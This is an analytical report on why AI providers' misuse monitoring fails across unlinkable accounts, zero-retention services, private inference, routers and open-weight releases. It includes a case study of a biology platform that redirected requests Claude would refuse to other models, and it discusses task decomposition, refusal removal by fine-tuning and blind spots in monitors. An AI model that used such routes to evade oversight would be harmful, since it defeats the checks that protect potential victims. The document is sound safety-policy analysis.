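A stateful monitor can combine only the evidence it receives. Even a company that keeps its weights private may be unable to link two accounts. Its customers may also use a competitor's model, it may have promised not to store their text, or it may sell through another company that alone knows who the customers are. One operation that Anthropic found in May 2026 benefited from all four gaps.

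### Accounts with no detectable link

A provider's log might contain requests for three harmless components from three accounts with different cards, networks and opening dates. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers at home, or the accounts might belong to a student, an engineer and a hobbyist who have never met. The log could be identical in both cases, because the only difference is what happens to the answers after they leave the provider's servers. Any rule the provider applies to the log will therefore treat both cases the same way, so a rule that stops an attacker by refusing the third request will also turn away an innocent stranger.

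A more capable monitor would not solve this, because it computes its embeddings, suspicion scores and summaries from the log, and they can't contain information that the log lacks. A better model might detect more reliably that A, B and C fit together, but the provider still wouldn't know whether anyone was combining them. Sun and colleagues make this argument in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* and show more generally that no monitor limited to such logs can reliably stop a persistent attacker without also refusing many honest users.

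Without a link between them, three accounts that each ask for a different component are also far more likely to belong to strangers than to one attacker. If 100,000 accounts ask for each of the three components in a month, there are 10¹⁵ ways to pick one account from each group. Even with a hundred attackers active, almost none of those combinations would belong to a single attacker.

The result applies only to accounts with no usable link between them. The distillation campaigns left several links, including shared payment cards and synchronised traffic, because they needed millions of answers. Someone who needs only three answers leaves far fewer traces, so this gap matters most for small operations.

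A provider needs evidence from outside the log to distinguish the two cases. A reliable identity check could show that one person had opened all three accounts, or at least make each extra account harder to open. A provider could also require authorisation for sensitive work, for example by asking a security firm to prove that its client has agreed to a test. Or it could keep some control over how customers use the answers, perhaps by running generated code on its own servers and observing what the code does. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity and authorisation checks reduce users' access and privacy somewhat. Someone with a stolen identity may still pass them.

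### Work divided among several companies' models

An operation can also use a second model that the provider can't observe, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In one of Anthropic's cases from September 2026, a user in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, then connected the software to another model that the user ran on an internal network. Anthropic could examine the work that went through Claude, but no API provider could observe what the second model did.

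Using several models isn't suspicious in itself. Honest developers often send difficult questions to an expensive model and routine ones to a cheap one, or switch when a service is down. A provider that notices it is receiving only part of a customer's work therefore can't conclude much from that.

### The biology research platform

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, including how well it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians who planned to do the work at a military institute.

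Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform relayed their requests through servers in the United States and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. If a request was sensitive and Claude would refuse it, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. For their own work, the developers used accounts outside the zero-retention service, some of which they got through resellers.

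Anthropic may have learned so much because of those other accounts. The company writes that the blocked request "would have normally been routed" through the platform, which suggests that this one arrived another way. If so, Anthropic made the discovery partly because the developers were careless.

Anthropic doesn't publish the other companies' records, but its description makes it possible to work out roughly what each could have seen alone.

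| Company | What it could probably see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests to Claude as they arrived, classifier results, and the developers' sessions outside the zero-retention channel | A stored history of the researchers' sessions, and everything sent to the competitor |
| The company providing zero-retention access | Its customer's account, payments and volume of use | A stored history of the text, and requests sent elsewhere |
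| The competitor | The sensitive requests that the platform redirected to its model | Claude's refusals, and the work that stayed with Claude |
| The platform's operator | Requests and answers from both models, and its own customers' accounts | Only what the researchers did outside the platform |

The competitor would have seen a customer sending many advanced virology questions, as a legitimate research tool might. Only Anthropic and the operator could know that Claude would refuse those questions, which was the most informative fact about them. Anthropic could not tell from its own traffic whether another model had answered a question soon after Claude refused it.

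Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the researchers kept accessing Claude through zero-retention partners.

The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. One of their tests would fail if a question that Claude would normally reject reached Claude. This change also removed evidence, because a request that never reaches Claude can't trigger its classifier. To Anthropic, a customer who has moved sensitive work elsewhere can look like one who has stopped doing it. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developers presented as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Honest developers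 also complain about excessive refusals, so the request would have been hard to recognise as evasion.

None of this proves that anyone was developing a weapon. Anthropic describes the people in its biology cases as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It also withholds the names of institutions and countries, so outsiders can't judge how significant the military connection was. Anthropic uses the case to argue for keeping customers' text, a policy it already favoured. But the gaps in what each company could observe don't depend on the researchers' intentions, and would have been the same for a platform that served only vaccine developers.

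### Zero data retention

Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to store customer data "where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so a record might show that a session triggered a cybersecurity warning without containing anything the user wrote.

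A provider that keeps records of warnings can ban an account that collects too many. These records are much less useful against task decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful task into smaller requests, because the requests that look harmless leave no warning to connect with the rest.

Most organisations that want zero data retention have ordinary reasons. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Law firms handle privileged documents, and drug companies have safety reports that only certain staff may read. European privacy law adds to the difficulty, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Zero data retention also limits what a thief could take in a breach or a curious employee could read.

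In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to misuse that spreads over many interactions. Since June 9, Anthropic has by default required at least 30 days' data retention for what it calls Covered Models, currently three versions each of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. In its risk report, Anthropic predicted that this would be unpopular and pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. On August 19, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The Next Web reports that The Wall Street Journal described this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's dissatisfied customers.

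Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in November. As a temporary measure, Anthropic also lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement if a customer misuses it.

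| Arrangement in late 2026 | Where the text stays | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for Covered Models | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Automated systems, and approved staff in limited cases |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage, if the customer chooses | Anthropic's automated systems and the customer's staff |
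| OpenAI, default | In OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | Automated systems, and OpenAI's staff in some cases |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | OpenAI's automated systems and the customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | In OpenAI's encrypted logs | Automated systems; people only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, for content its classifiers flag | Automated systems and OpenAI's staff |

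OpenAI can impose the last two arrangements on particular customers who would otherwise have zero data retention. It reserves Safety Retention for investigating or preventing severe risks, and gives the customer written notice beforehand. The notice is fair to honest customers, but it also gives a dishonest customer time to leave.

Private Retention may preserve less than its name suggests. OpenAI's terms mention keeping flagged content and a sample of requests, but do not give the sample's size. If it were 1% of requests, and the classifier flagged none of the three parts of a divided task, the chance that all three were sampled would be one in a million.

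The two systems with customer-controlled storage make it possible to compare a customer's sessions over time, which ordinary zero data retention does not. They are well suited to a customer such as a bank, when the misuse comes from an employee or a stolen password. Anthropic sends warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and the bank has good reason to act on them. But if the customer is running the operation, the warning goes to the people responsible for the misuse. If the biology platform had been the customer, its operator would have learned which activity had attracted attention.

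OpenAI reduces this problem by also receiving the category and severity of each alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff still can't read the text unless the customer shares it, so they may have to either ban the customer on very little evidence or rely on the customer's explanation.

It is also unclear how well either system would detect an operation spread over several customers. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's explains whether the system can compare text in one customer's storage with text in another's. If it can't, keeping each customer's text for longer won't reveal the connection between them.

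Anthropic's retention rule would not have applied to the biology platform either, because the researchers did not use Fable or Mythos. Eligible customers can still use Anthropic's other models with zero data retention. Starting with the most capable models makes sense, since they can do the most harm. But an operation can accomplish a lot with a weaker model, especially if it sends the difficult requests to another company.

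### Private inference

Under zero data retention, a company promises not to keep text it can read. Private inference services instead try to make the text unreadable to the company. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server and on a disk, but the server normally has to decrypt it before the model can answer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that shields data even while a program is using it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that even a provider with full administrative control of its servers can't read data inside this environment, and gives Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as examples.

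Before sending a prompt, the user's device asks the server to prove which software it is running, a step called remote attestation. If the device trusts that software, it encrypts the prompt so that only a protected environment on the server can open it. The model runs in that environment, which encrypts the answer before sending it back. The user still has to trust the hardware's maker and whoever checked the software, but no longer has to rely only on the provider's promise.

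Safety checks are still possible with private inference. A classifier can run inside the protected environment and refuse a harmful request without showing it to anyone. If the software kept an encrypted record of earlier sessions, a stateful monitor could also run there and look for patterns its designers had anticipated. But staff couldn't read an odd cluster of conversations to find out what it was.

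In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such technology can improve both safety and privacy, with guarantees that outsiders can audit. This is an optimistic view from someone building the technology, as Tetali leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, but the talk also lists appeals, incidents and software updates as difficulties. A customer who appeals a wrongful ban may have to reveal the conversation, because nobody at the provider can read it. Users trust the service only after checking its software, so adding a new misuse check may require another round of verification. Monitors may need frequent changes, as Brown and colleagues' online monitor did during testing.

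### When another company knows the customer

Selling a model through cloud companies can divide the customer records as well as the text. Anthropic says that Google, like AWS, holds the retained text from its own cloud service. Someone who uses Claude through both companies and through Anthropic's API may have three unlinked customer records. Each company can check whether its own accounts share a payment card, but to find a card used at all three, they would have to compare records, perhaps with a protocol that reveals only the matches.

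When a business builds an app on a model, it may be the only company that knows who sent each request. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their own users' conduct. But a small company may have no one who can investigate misuse, and it may be reluctant to lose a paying user over a vague suspicion.

Resellers deliberately hide their customers. One researcher used a relay to write a grant application on pox viruses with Claude. The researcher's work took about an hour, while the relay exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic could identify the application from its content, but the account belonged to the relay and had a randomly generated email address.

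A provider can sometimes learn more about a user from the text of a request than from the account. One request that Moonshot secretly passed to Claude came from a person who asked whether someone in surveillance footage was behaving abnormally. Anthropic judged that the user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, although the account records pointed only to Moonshot's network of fake accounts. Without the text, Anthropic would have had little chance of discovering the likely military link.

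An account can also identify the wrong person. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who looked up the account would have found the company instead of the attackers. A stricter identity check when the company opened its account would not have helped, because the company was a real customer. A sudden change in how the key was used might have exposed the theft, but only to someone who could compare the new activity with the old.

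## What is lost when the weights are public

Even with all of these gaps, an API provider can still close an account, change a filter or switch a model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up those powers over every copy that other people run. An inference host takes over some of them when a user rents the model from it, but no one takes them over when a user runs the model on private hardware. The table compares both cases with a closed model served through its developer's own API.

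| Function | Open weights at an inference host | Open weights on private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering unknown misuse | Weakened: a host can search only the text it stores | Lost |
| Linking accounts | Weakened: possible only within one host | Lost: there are no accounts |
| Banning users | Weakened: the user can take the same model elsewhere | Lost |
| Warning victims | Kept if the host stores text and examines it, otherwise weakened | Lost |
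| Measuring prevalence | Weakened: each host can measure only its own traffic | Lost |
| Correcting safeguards | Kept for the host's own filters, weakened for the model itself | Lost, except for users who want the correction |
| Withdrawing the model | Weakened: each host decides for itself | Lost |

### What a host can still do

A company needs stored text from many users to discover misuse that nobody anticipated. A host could cluster its customers' conversations, as Anthropic does with Clio. But Fireworks stores no prompts to open models by default, so it would have nothing to cluster. Dividing the traffic among hosts also makes patterns smaller. An operation with 1,000 conversations might form a distinct cluster in one company's records, but if ten hosts each served 100 of them, perhaps none would notice.

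A company that hosts an open-weight model can link its own customers' accounts through shared payment cards, network addresses and timing. But when it bans accounts, it is less likely to see their work resume on new ones, because the work could move to a competitor that hosts the same model. The first host would see only that the work had stopped. In the distillation cases, work resuming on new accounts was some of the best evidence.

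For the same reason, a host's ban is a much milder penalty than a ban from Claude, which forces the user to find another way to access it or settle for a different model. Tse and colleagues point out that an open release reaches every kind of user at once, from beginners to well-funded teams, with no way to exclude some of them.

If the name of a company under attack appears in an API provider's logs, a provider that reads them can warn the company. A host that stores and examines text can do the same. When the attacker runs the model on private hardware, the victim has to notice the attack on its own, or an outside investigator has to find traces of it.

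Adding up the hosts' figures would not show how common misuse is, because those figures leave out private use. Suppose that hosts handle 60% of a model's use and find that one session in 10,000 is harmful. If private users misuse the model at the same rate, the overall rate is also one in 10,000. If they misuse it ten times as often, which is plausible because people with something to hide have more reason to avoid hosts, the overall rate is 4.6 in 10,000. If they never misuse it, the overall rate is 0.6 in 10,000. No one could tell which rate is right, or whether the hosts' share is 60%.

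A host can update its own filters at any time, but a flaw in the model itself is harder to correct. Tse and colleagues note that a developer's fix for an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to adopt it. A hospital that runs the model privately would probably install a version with better safeguards, but someone who uses the model for fraud has no reason to.

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models for every customer worldwide. The developer of an open-weight model can only remove its own download page and ask other hosts to stop offering the model. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. Neither measure affects a copy that someone already has and wants to keep.

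### Precautions before release

Because so few controls still work after the weights are published, developers try to do more beforehand. The institute's researchers consider it especially important to remove dangerous material from the training data and to run audits in which testers have full access to the weights.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is attractive because users can't restore a skill the model never learned. In experiments by UK AISI and its partners, filtering was over ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added after training. According to Casper and colleagues, it took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics. It also doesn't stop a model from using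 dangerous information that a user pastes into the prompt, such as a chapter from a textbook.

Defences added after training are weaker. When outside testers attack them, the best have held for only several hundred steps of further training. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a developer can't count on such defences to stop a determined user.

Developers can also release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and adjust their plans if they observe misuse during the API stage. This also gives outsiders time to test the model. The joint UK-US study *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluated Moonshot's model in July, when its weights were due to be released 11 days after its launch. But a developer learns only about the people who use the API, and someone who would rather not leave a record can wait if they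 expect the weights within weeks.

Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, to leave a wider margin of safety. They would also judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could turn it into, which requires the developer to try modifying its own model for harmful purposes.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

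Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a version that someone has retrained.

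The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. In one version, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text.

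The training raised several of the biology scores considerably. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model outscored human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's closed model o3, with its refusals removed, beat the retrained gpt-oss on every internal biology test but one, which gpt-oss led by one point. The two performed about equally on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The retrained model beat DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with browsing, by roughly three to five points.

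Training gpt-oss for cybersecurity made little difference. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In five simulated networks, neither o3 nor either version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

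The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably overstated how much danger it added. But they may have underestimated its maximum danger, because their training data were limited and their software for running the model was simple. A real attacker could also keep improving the model for years, using tools that didn't exist in 2025.

The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. This is weak evidence against more thorough data filtering, because halving the material is far from removing it.

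Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI measured its model against a moving target, under its own rules and without outside oversight. The lack of oversight matters more than it might for a closed model, because a regulator that later disagreed couldn't reverse the release. The article adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release.

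### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot published a different kind of test in October 2026, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

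Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Each version had three attempts to exploit each flaw and take control of the program. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

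The 90.5% score belongs to a version that Moonshot never released, but the model the public got is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the security material lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. Much of a model's skill at exploiting software evidently comes from general programming ability. The reduction may be somewhat larger than it looks, because both scores are close to the maximum and the released model failed twice as often as the unreleased one.

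Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Its own figures lend this some support. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so removing the skills lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of an existing open-weight rival to below it. But the test doesn't measure how quickly a user could restore those skills with further training, as OpenAI's study tried to do.

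### Why a forecast can't replace a count

Both companies estimated what someone could do with a model, whereas a count of actual uses would show what people do with it. The amount of misuse depends on how many people try, how many of them choose this model and how many succeed, and a capability test helps estimate only the last of these. If one attempt in ten would succeed, ten attempts a year lead to about one success and 10,000 lead to about a thousand, but the test result is the same in both cases.

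Forecasters also use counts to find their mistakes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. A major attack would be conspicuous, so people could check at least some of the predictions against it. But if a forecast of routine fraud with an open-weight model were wrong by a factor of ten, no comparable event would reveal the error.

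Even an accurate forecast has limited use against a particular operation. It can help a government decide how much to spend on defence, but it doesn't identify accounts to close or victims to warn.

### The case that the loss is small

Capable attackers often choose closed models even when open ones are available. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored, used Claude Code even though Chinese companies were already publishing strong open-weight models. An attacker who wants the best tool has a reason to accept some risk of detection. Such cases are evidence that open weights don't draw every serious attacker away from the API providers. But we can't tell from them what most attackers prefer, because the published cases come largely from companies that can observe only their own models.

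API monitoring misses many malicious operations, so not every operation that moves to private hardware is a lost discovery. Suppose a provider would catch 20 of every 100 operations. If 30 of the 100 move, the expected loss is about six discoveries. The loss would be larger if the operations most likely to get caught were also the most likely to move. But an attacker who splits a task among unlinkable accounts may have escaped the provider's notice anyway.

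The strongest argument concerns marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine, a closed model or last month's open model, another release changes little. OpenAI relied on this argument for gpt-oss, and Moonshot made a version of it for K3.1 Pro.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has applied similar reasoning to hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned of severe consequences if such capabilities spread. Lambert thinks Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has since reached that level, but more than a month after its weights came out, he wrote that little seemed to have changed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) also stresses that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI, a research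 group, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still need to get people to visit the page.

Lambert has since become less confident. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert wrote that "fine" might not be the right word for what was coming, but still expected the industry to adapt.

The first of two weaknesses in the added-risk argument is that small additions accumulate. If each new model is 5% more capable than the best open-weight model before it, every release looks minor, but ten of them add up to a 63% increase. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

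The other weakness matters more for detection. OpenAI used o3 without its refusals to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards. That is a reasonable comparison of capability, but an attacker who got the same help from o3 would have left requests, payments and account details with OpenAI, while one who ran gpt-oss at home would not. An open-weight model can therefore make existing misuse harder to discover even if it adds no new capability. Comparing the model with other open-weight models gives a better estimate of that loss. The added loss is small if the model only equals them, because the capability was already available without anyone watching, and much larger if it is the first open-weight model to reach a new level.

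### The case that the loss is large

Open-weight models reach new levels of capability soon after closed models do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two open-weight models in 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that later results for Kimi K3 fit the 2026 range.

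If the gap stays this small, an API provider that detects a dangerous new use of its model may have only about half a year before people can do the same thing unobserved. Defenders can still use that time to repair software. UK AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's large jump, and that the simulated networks had no active defenders.

Lower cost may also draw attackers to open-weight models. The institute estimates that one long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable there, but an attacker may accept that in exchange for about 70 attempts for the price of one Claude run.

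The models' built-in refusals hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that users can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model, which could make a release catastrophically irreversible. Once one skilled team has done this, it can share the altered model for people without technical skills to download. Monitoring a closed model offers a second chance to catch someone who gets past the refusals, but that chance is lost when the model runs on private hardware.

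Mistakes can also do more harm when a release can't be reversed. If an API provider misjudges a model, the harm can continue until the provider notices and acts, whereas a misjudged open-weight model stays available for as long as anyone wants it. Better models will eventually replace it for most purposes, but attackers can keep using it if it still meets their needs.

The lack of reported disasters is less reassuring than Lambert suggests. Suppose that 20 harmful operations use an open model on private hardware, and that each has a 2% chance of being publicly linked to the model. The chance that the public hears of none of them is about 67%. If the model were closed and its API provider had a 30% chance of catching and reporting each operation, that chance would be below 0.1%. A lack of reports would therefore be strong evidence that the closed model is safe, but almost no evidence that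 the open one is.

This applies to some kinds of harm more than others. If criminals had used an open-weight model to shut down a country's payment system, people would have noticed the damage even if they didn't know which model was used. Lambert's observation therefore counts against the most extreme predictions about models like GLM-5.3, but it is much weaker evidence about fraud, spying or weapons procurement, which the people involved try to hide from the victim.

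### What users gain when no one is watching

Most people who run a model privately have nothing criminal to hide, and the privacy that protects a fraudster also protects them. A clinic that runs a model on its own computers can summarise patient records without sending them to another company. Zero data retention offers similar privacy, but the clinic has to trust the provider's promise and accept its exceptions. Tse and colleagues add that private models can work without a reliable internet connection.

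Private use also makes people less dependent on one company. When the US government's order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers who had done nothing wrong lost both models at once. An organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model could not have lost it this way. UK AISI considers it a benefit that providers can't change or retire such a model once it is in use. The same property prevents a developer from withdrawing a dangerous model, so a reliable way to recall open weights would also remove much of the reason for wanting them.

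The third benefit is protection from political monitoring. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic analysed conversations that were even loosely related to politics or voting. It was looking for abuse, but another company could have worse motives, and a government could demand the records. A journalist in an authoritarian country might want help reading leaked documents, and a provider's privacy policy may not protect those conversations from a court order or a police raid. If the journalist runs a model on a laptop, the police may still seize the laptop, but no company has a copy to hand over, and no one can search thousands of journalists' conversations at once.

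Security professionals' work is easy to mistake for an attack. If they run an open-weight model on their own machines, they can study a flaw in their employer's software without triggering a monitor or revealing the flaw to another company.

These benefits are harder to get with the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to four bits each. A clinic, a journalist or a small-time fraudster can't run that on an ordinary computer. Organisations with their own data centres can use such a model unobserved, but most other people have to rent either the model or the machines, and their privacy then depends on what the provider records.

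## What hosts, model hubs and cloud companies can observe

Someone who rents an open-weight model, or rents the machines to run it on, leaves records with other companies. A routing service may pass the user's text to the inference host, which processes it. A model hub such as Hugging Face distributes the weights, and a cloud company may own the hardware. These companies keep records mainly for billing and running their services, so the records often lack what an investigator would need.

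### Hosts and routers

An inference host handles the most informative data, but may keep it only until the model answers, as Fireworks does by default. Doubleword, a London-based host, lets customers delete their content at any time and can't train on it unless they agree, according to its *Data Usage Policy* (2026). These terms protect privacy, but a dishonest customer could delete the evidence before anyone looks for it, unless the host keeps a separate copy.

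A router lets customers use models on many hosts through a single account. OpenRouter, a large American one, stores metadata about every request, such as the number of tokens and the delay. It normally keeps the text only if the customer opts in, and offers a 1% discount to those who let the company use it. Customers can't have their activity logs deleted, according to an OpenRouter help page, so the metadata may long outlast the text.

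OpenRouter also scans requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, including requests with zero data retention, and may keep what it flags for human review and reporting. A router can therefore check text without storing all of it. It could run classifiers for other harms in the same way, but their flags would be harder to act on because, unlike child sexual abuse material, which is illegal whoever sends it, some flagged requests may be legitimate. For example, a request to test a login page may come from the page's owner.

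Some of the services available through OpenRouter come with "Safety Retention", which lets OpenRouter or the host keep any prompt and answer solely to prevent abuse. Customers can exclude these services in their privacy settings, so the stored text comes only from people who accept storage or haven't changed the setting. These are probably not the people an investigator most wants to find.

A user banned by one host can move to another, but if they reach both through one router account, the router can observe the move and close the account. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenRouter's terms let it suspend or limit an account if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or other people. The terms don't show how often it does so. Far less is public about enforcement by hosts and routers than about enforcement by Anthropic, which publishes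 totals for bans and appeals.

Routing can also reduce what each host can observe. OpenRouter now chooses a host for each request based on price, speed and reliability, so one customer's requests may go to several hosts. A host may also know only that the traffic came from the router, so it has some of the text but can't tell which requests came from the same person. The router knows who the customer is but usually doesn't keep the text.

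### What a router can learn from metadata

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can infer without reading prompts. OpenRouter scores each API key from 0 to 1 using seven signals, including how often the key's requests use tools and how much time passes between them. It calls keys that score at least 0.5 agentic and those that score below 0.25 human. In October 2026, four in five requests from agentic keys involved a tool, compared with one in a hundred from human keys. The median pause between requests was 8.5 seconds for agentic keys and 47 seconds for human ones.

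A router could use similar signals to look for accounts that one program controls, or for a sudden change in how a stolen key is used. But OpenRouter cautions that its labels describe how a key behaves, not who is behind it. An agent that repairs software and one that attacks it might have almost the same score.

Ordinary use can also change until an old warning sign becomes common. Investigators of the 2025 espionage campaign noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote. On OpenRouter in October 2026, input made up 99% of the tokens that agentic keys used, because agents usually send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. A monitor that flagged every account with a high ratio of input to output would now flag many harmless agents.

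OpenRouter also classifies a small sample of prompts by subject. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, classified using up to the first 1,000 characters of each. Labels such as "programming" and "role-play" are useful for market research, but "programming" fits both a programmer fixing a flaw and one exploiting it. An operation that sent 1,000 requests would have two or three in such a sample on average. If a customer hasn't agreed to let OpenRouter use their text, OpenRouter stores the labels anonymously, so it couldn't connect even those few requests to an account.

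### How much open-weight use there is

OpenRouter's token studies are the best public measurement of how much people use open-weight models. OpenRouter processed 3.13 quadrillion tokens in 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026, or about 15,000 tokens per request. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. That week, the platform processed 250 trillion tokens, about 195 trillion of them through open-weight models.

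OpenRouter's figures are counts of traffic, not survey estimates, and they cover many competing models and hosts. OpenRouter says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has used the platform's request counts to measure how widely models have spread. The counts are good evidence that open-weight models have become much more popular among OpenRouter's customers.

The 78% is a share of tokens, not of users or conversations. The average agentic request in October had 86,200 tokens, while the average human one had about 3,500, so a hundred people asking one question each would use about as many tokens as an agent making four requests. In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. The shares also differ when measured by spending, nearly three-quarters of which still went to closed models.

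OpenRouter's figures also don't cover the whole market. Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, points out that they leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private deployments and consumer apps. Someone who uses only Claude can buy it from Anthropic, while someone who wants to compare a dozen cheap models has more reason to use a router. The open-weight share is therefore probably higher on OpenRouter than among paid APIs as a whole. Leaving out private deployments has the opposite effect, since people can run open-weight models on their own machines but can't do that with Claude.

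No one knows how much open-weight use is private. If OpenRouter handled a tenth of all open-weight use, its 195 trillion weekly tokens would imply a total of about 2 quadrillion a week, or about 20 quadrillion if it handled a hundredth. Hosts and cloud companies could narrow the range by publishing their own counts, but people who run models on private machines don't need to report their use to anyone. Researchers could survey companies about how they use such models, though the answers would be least reliable from people with something to hide.

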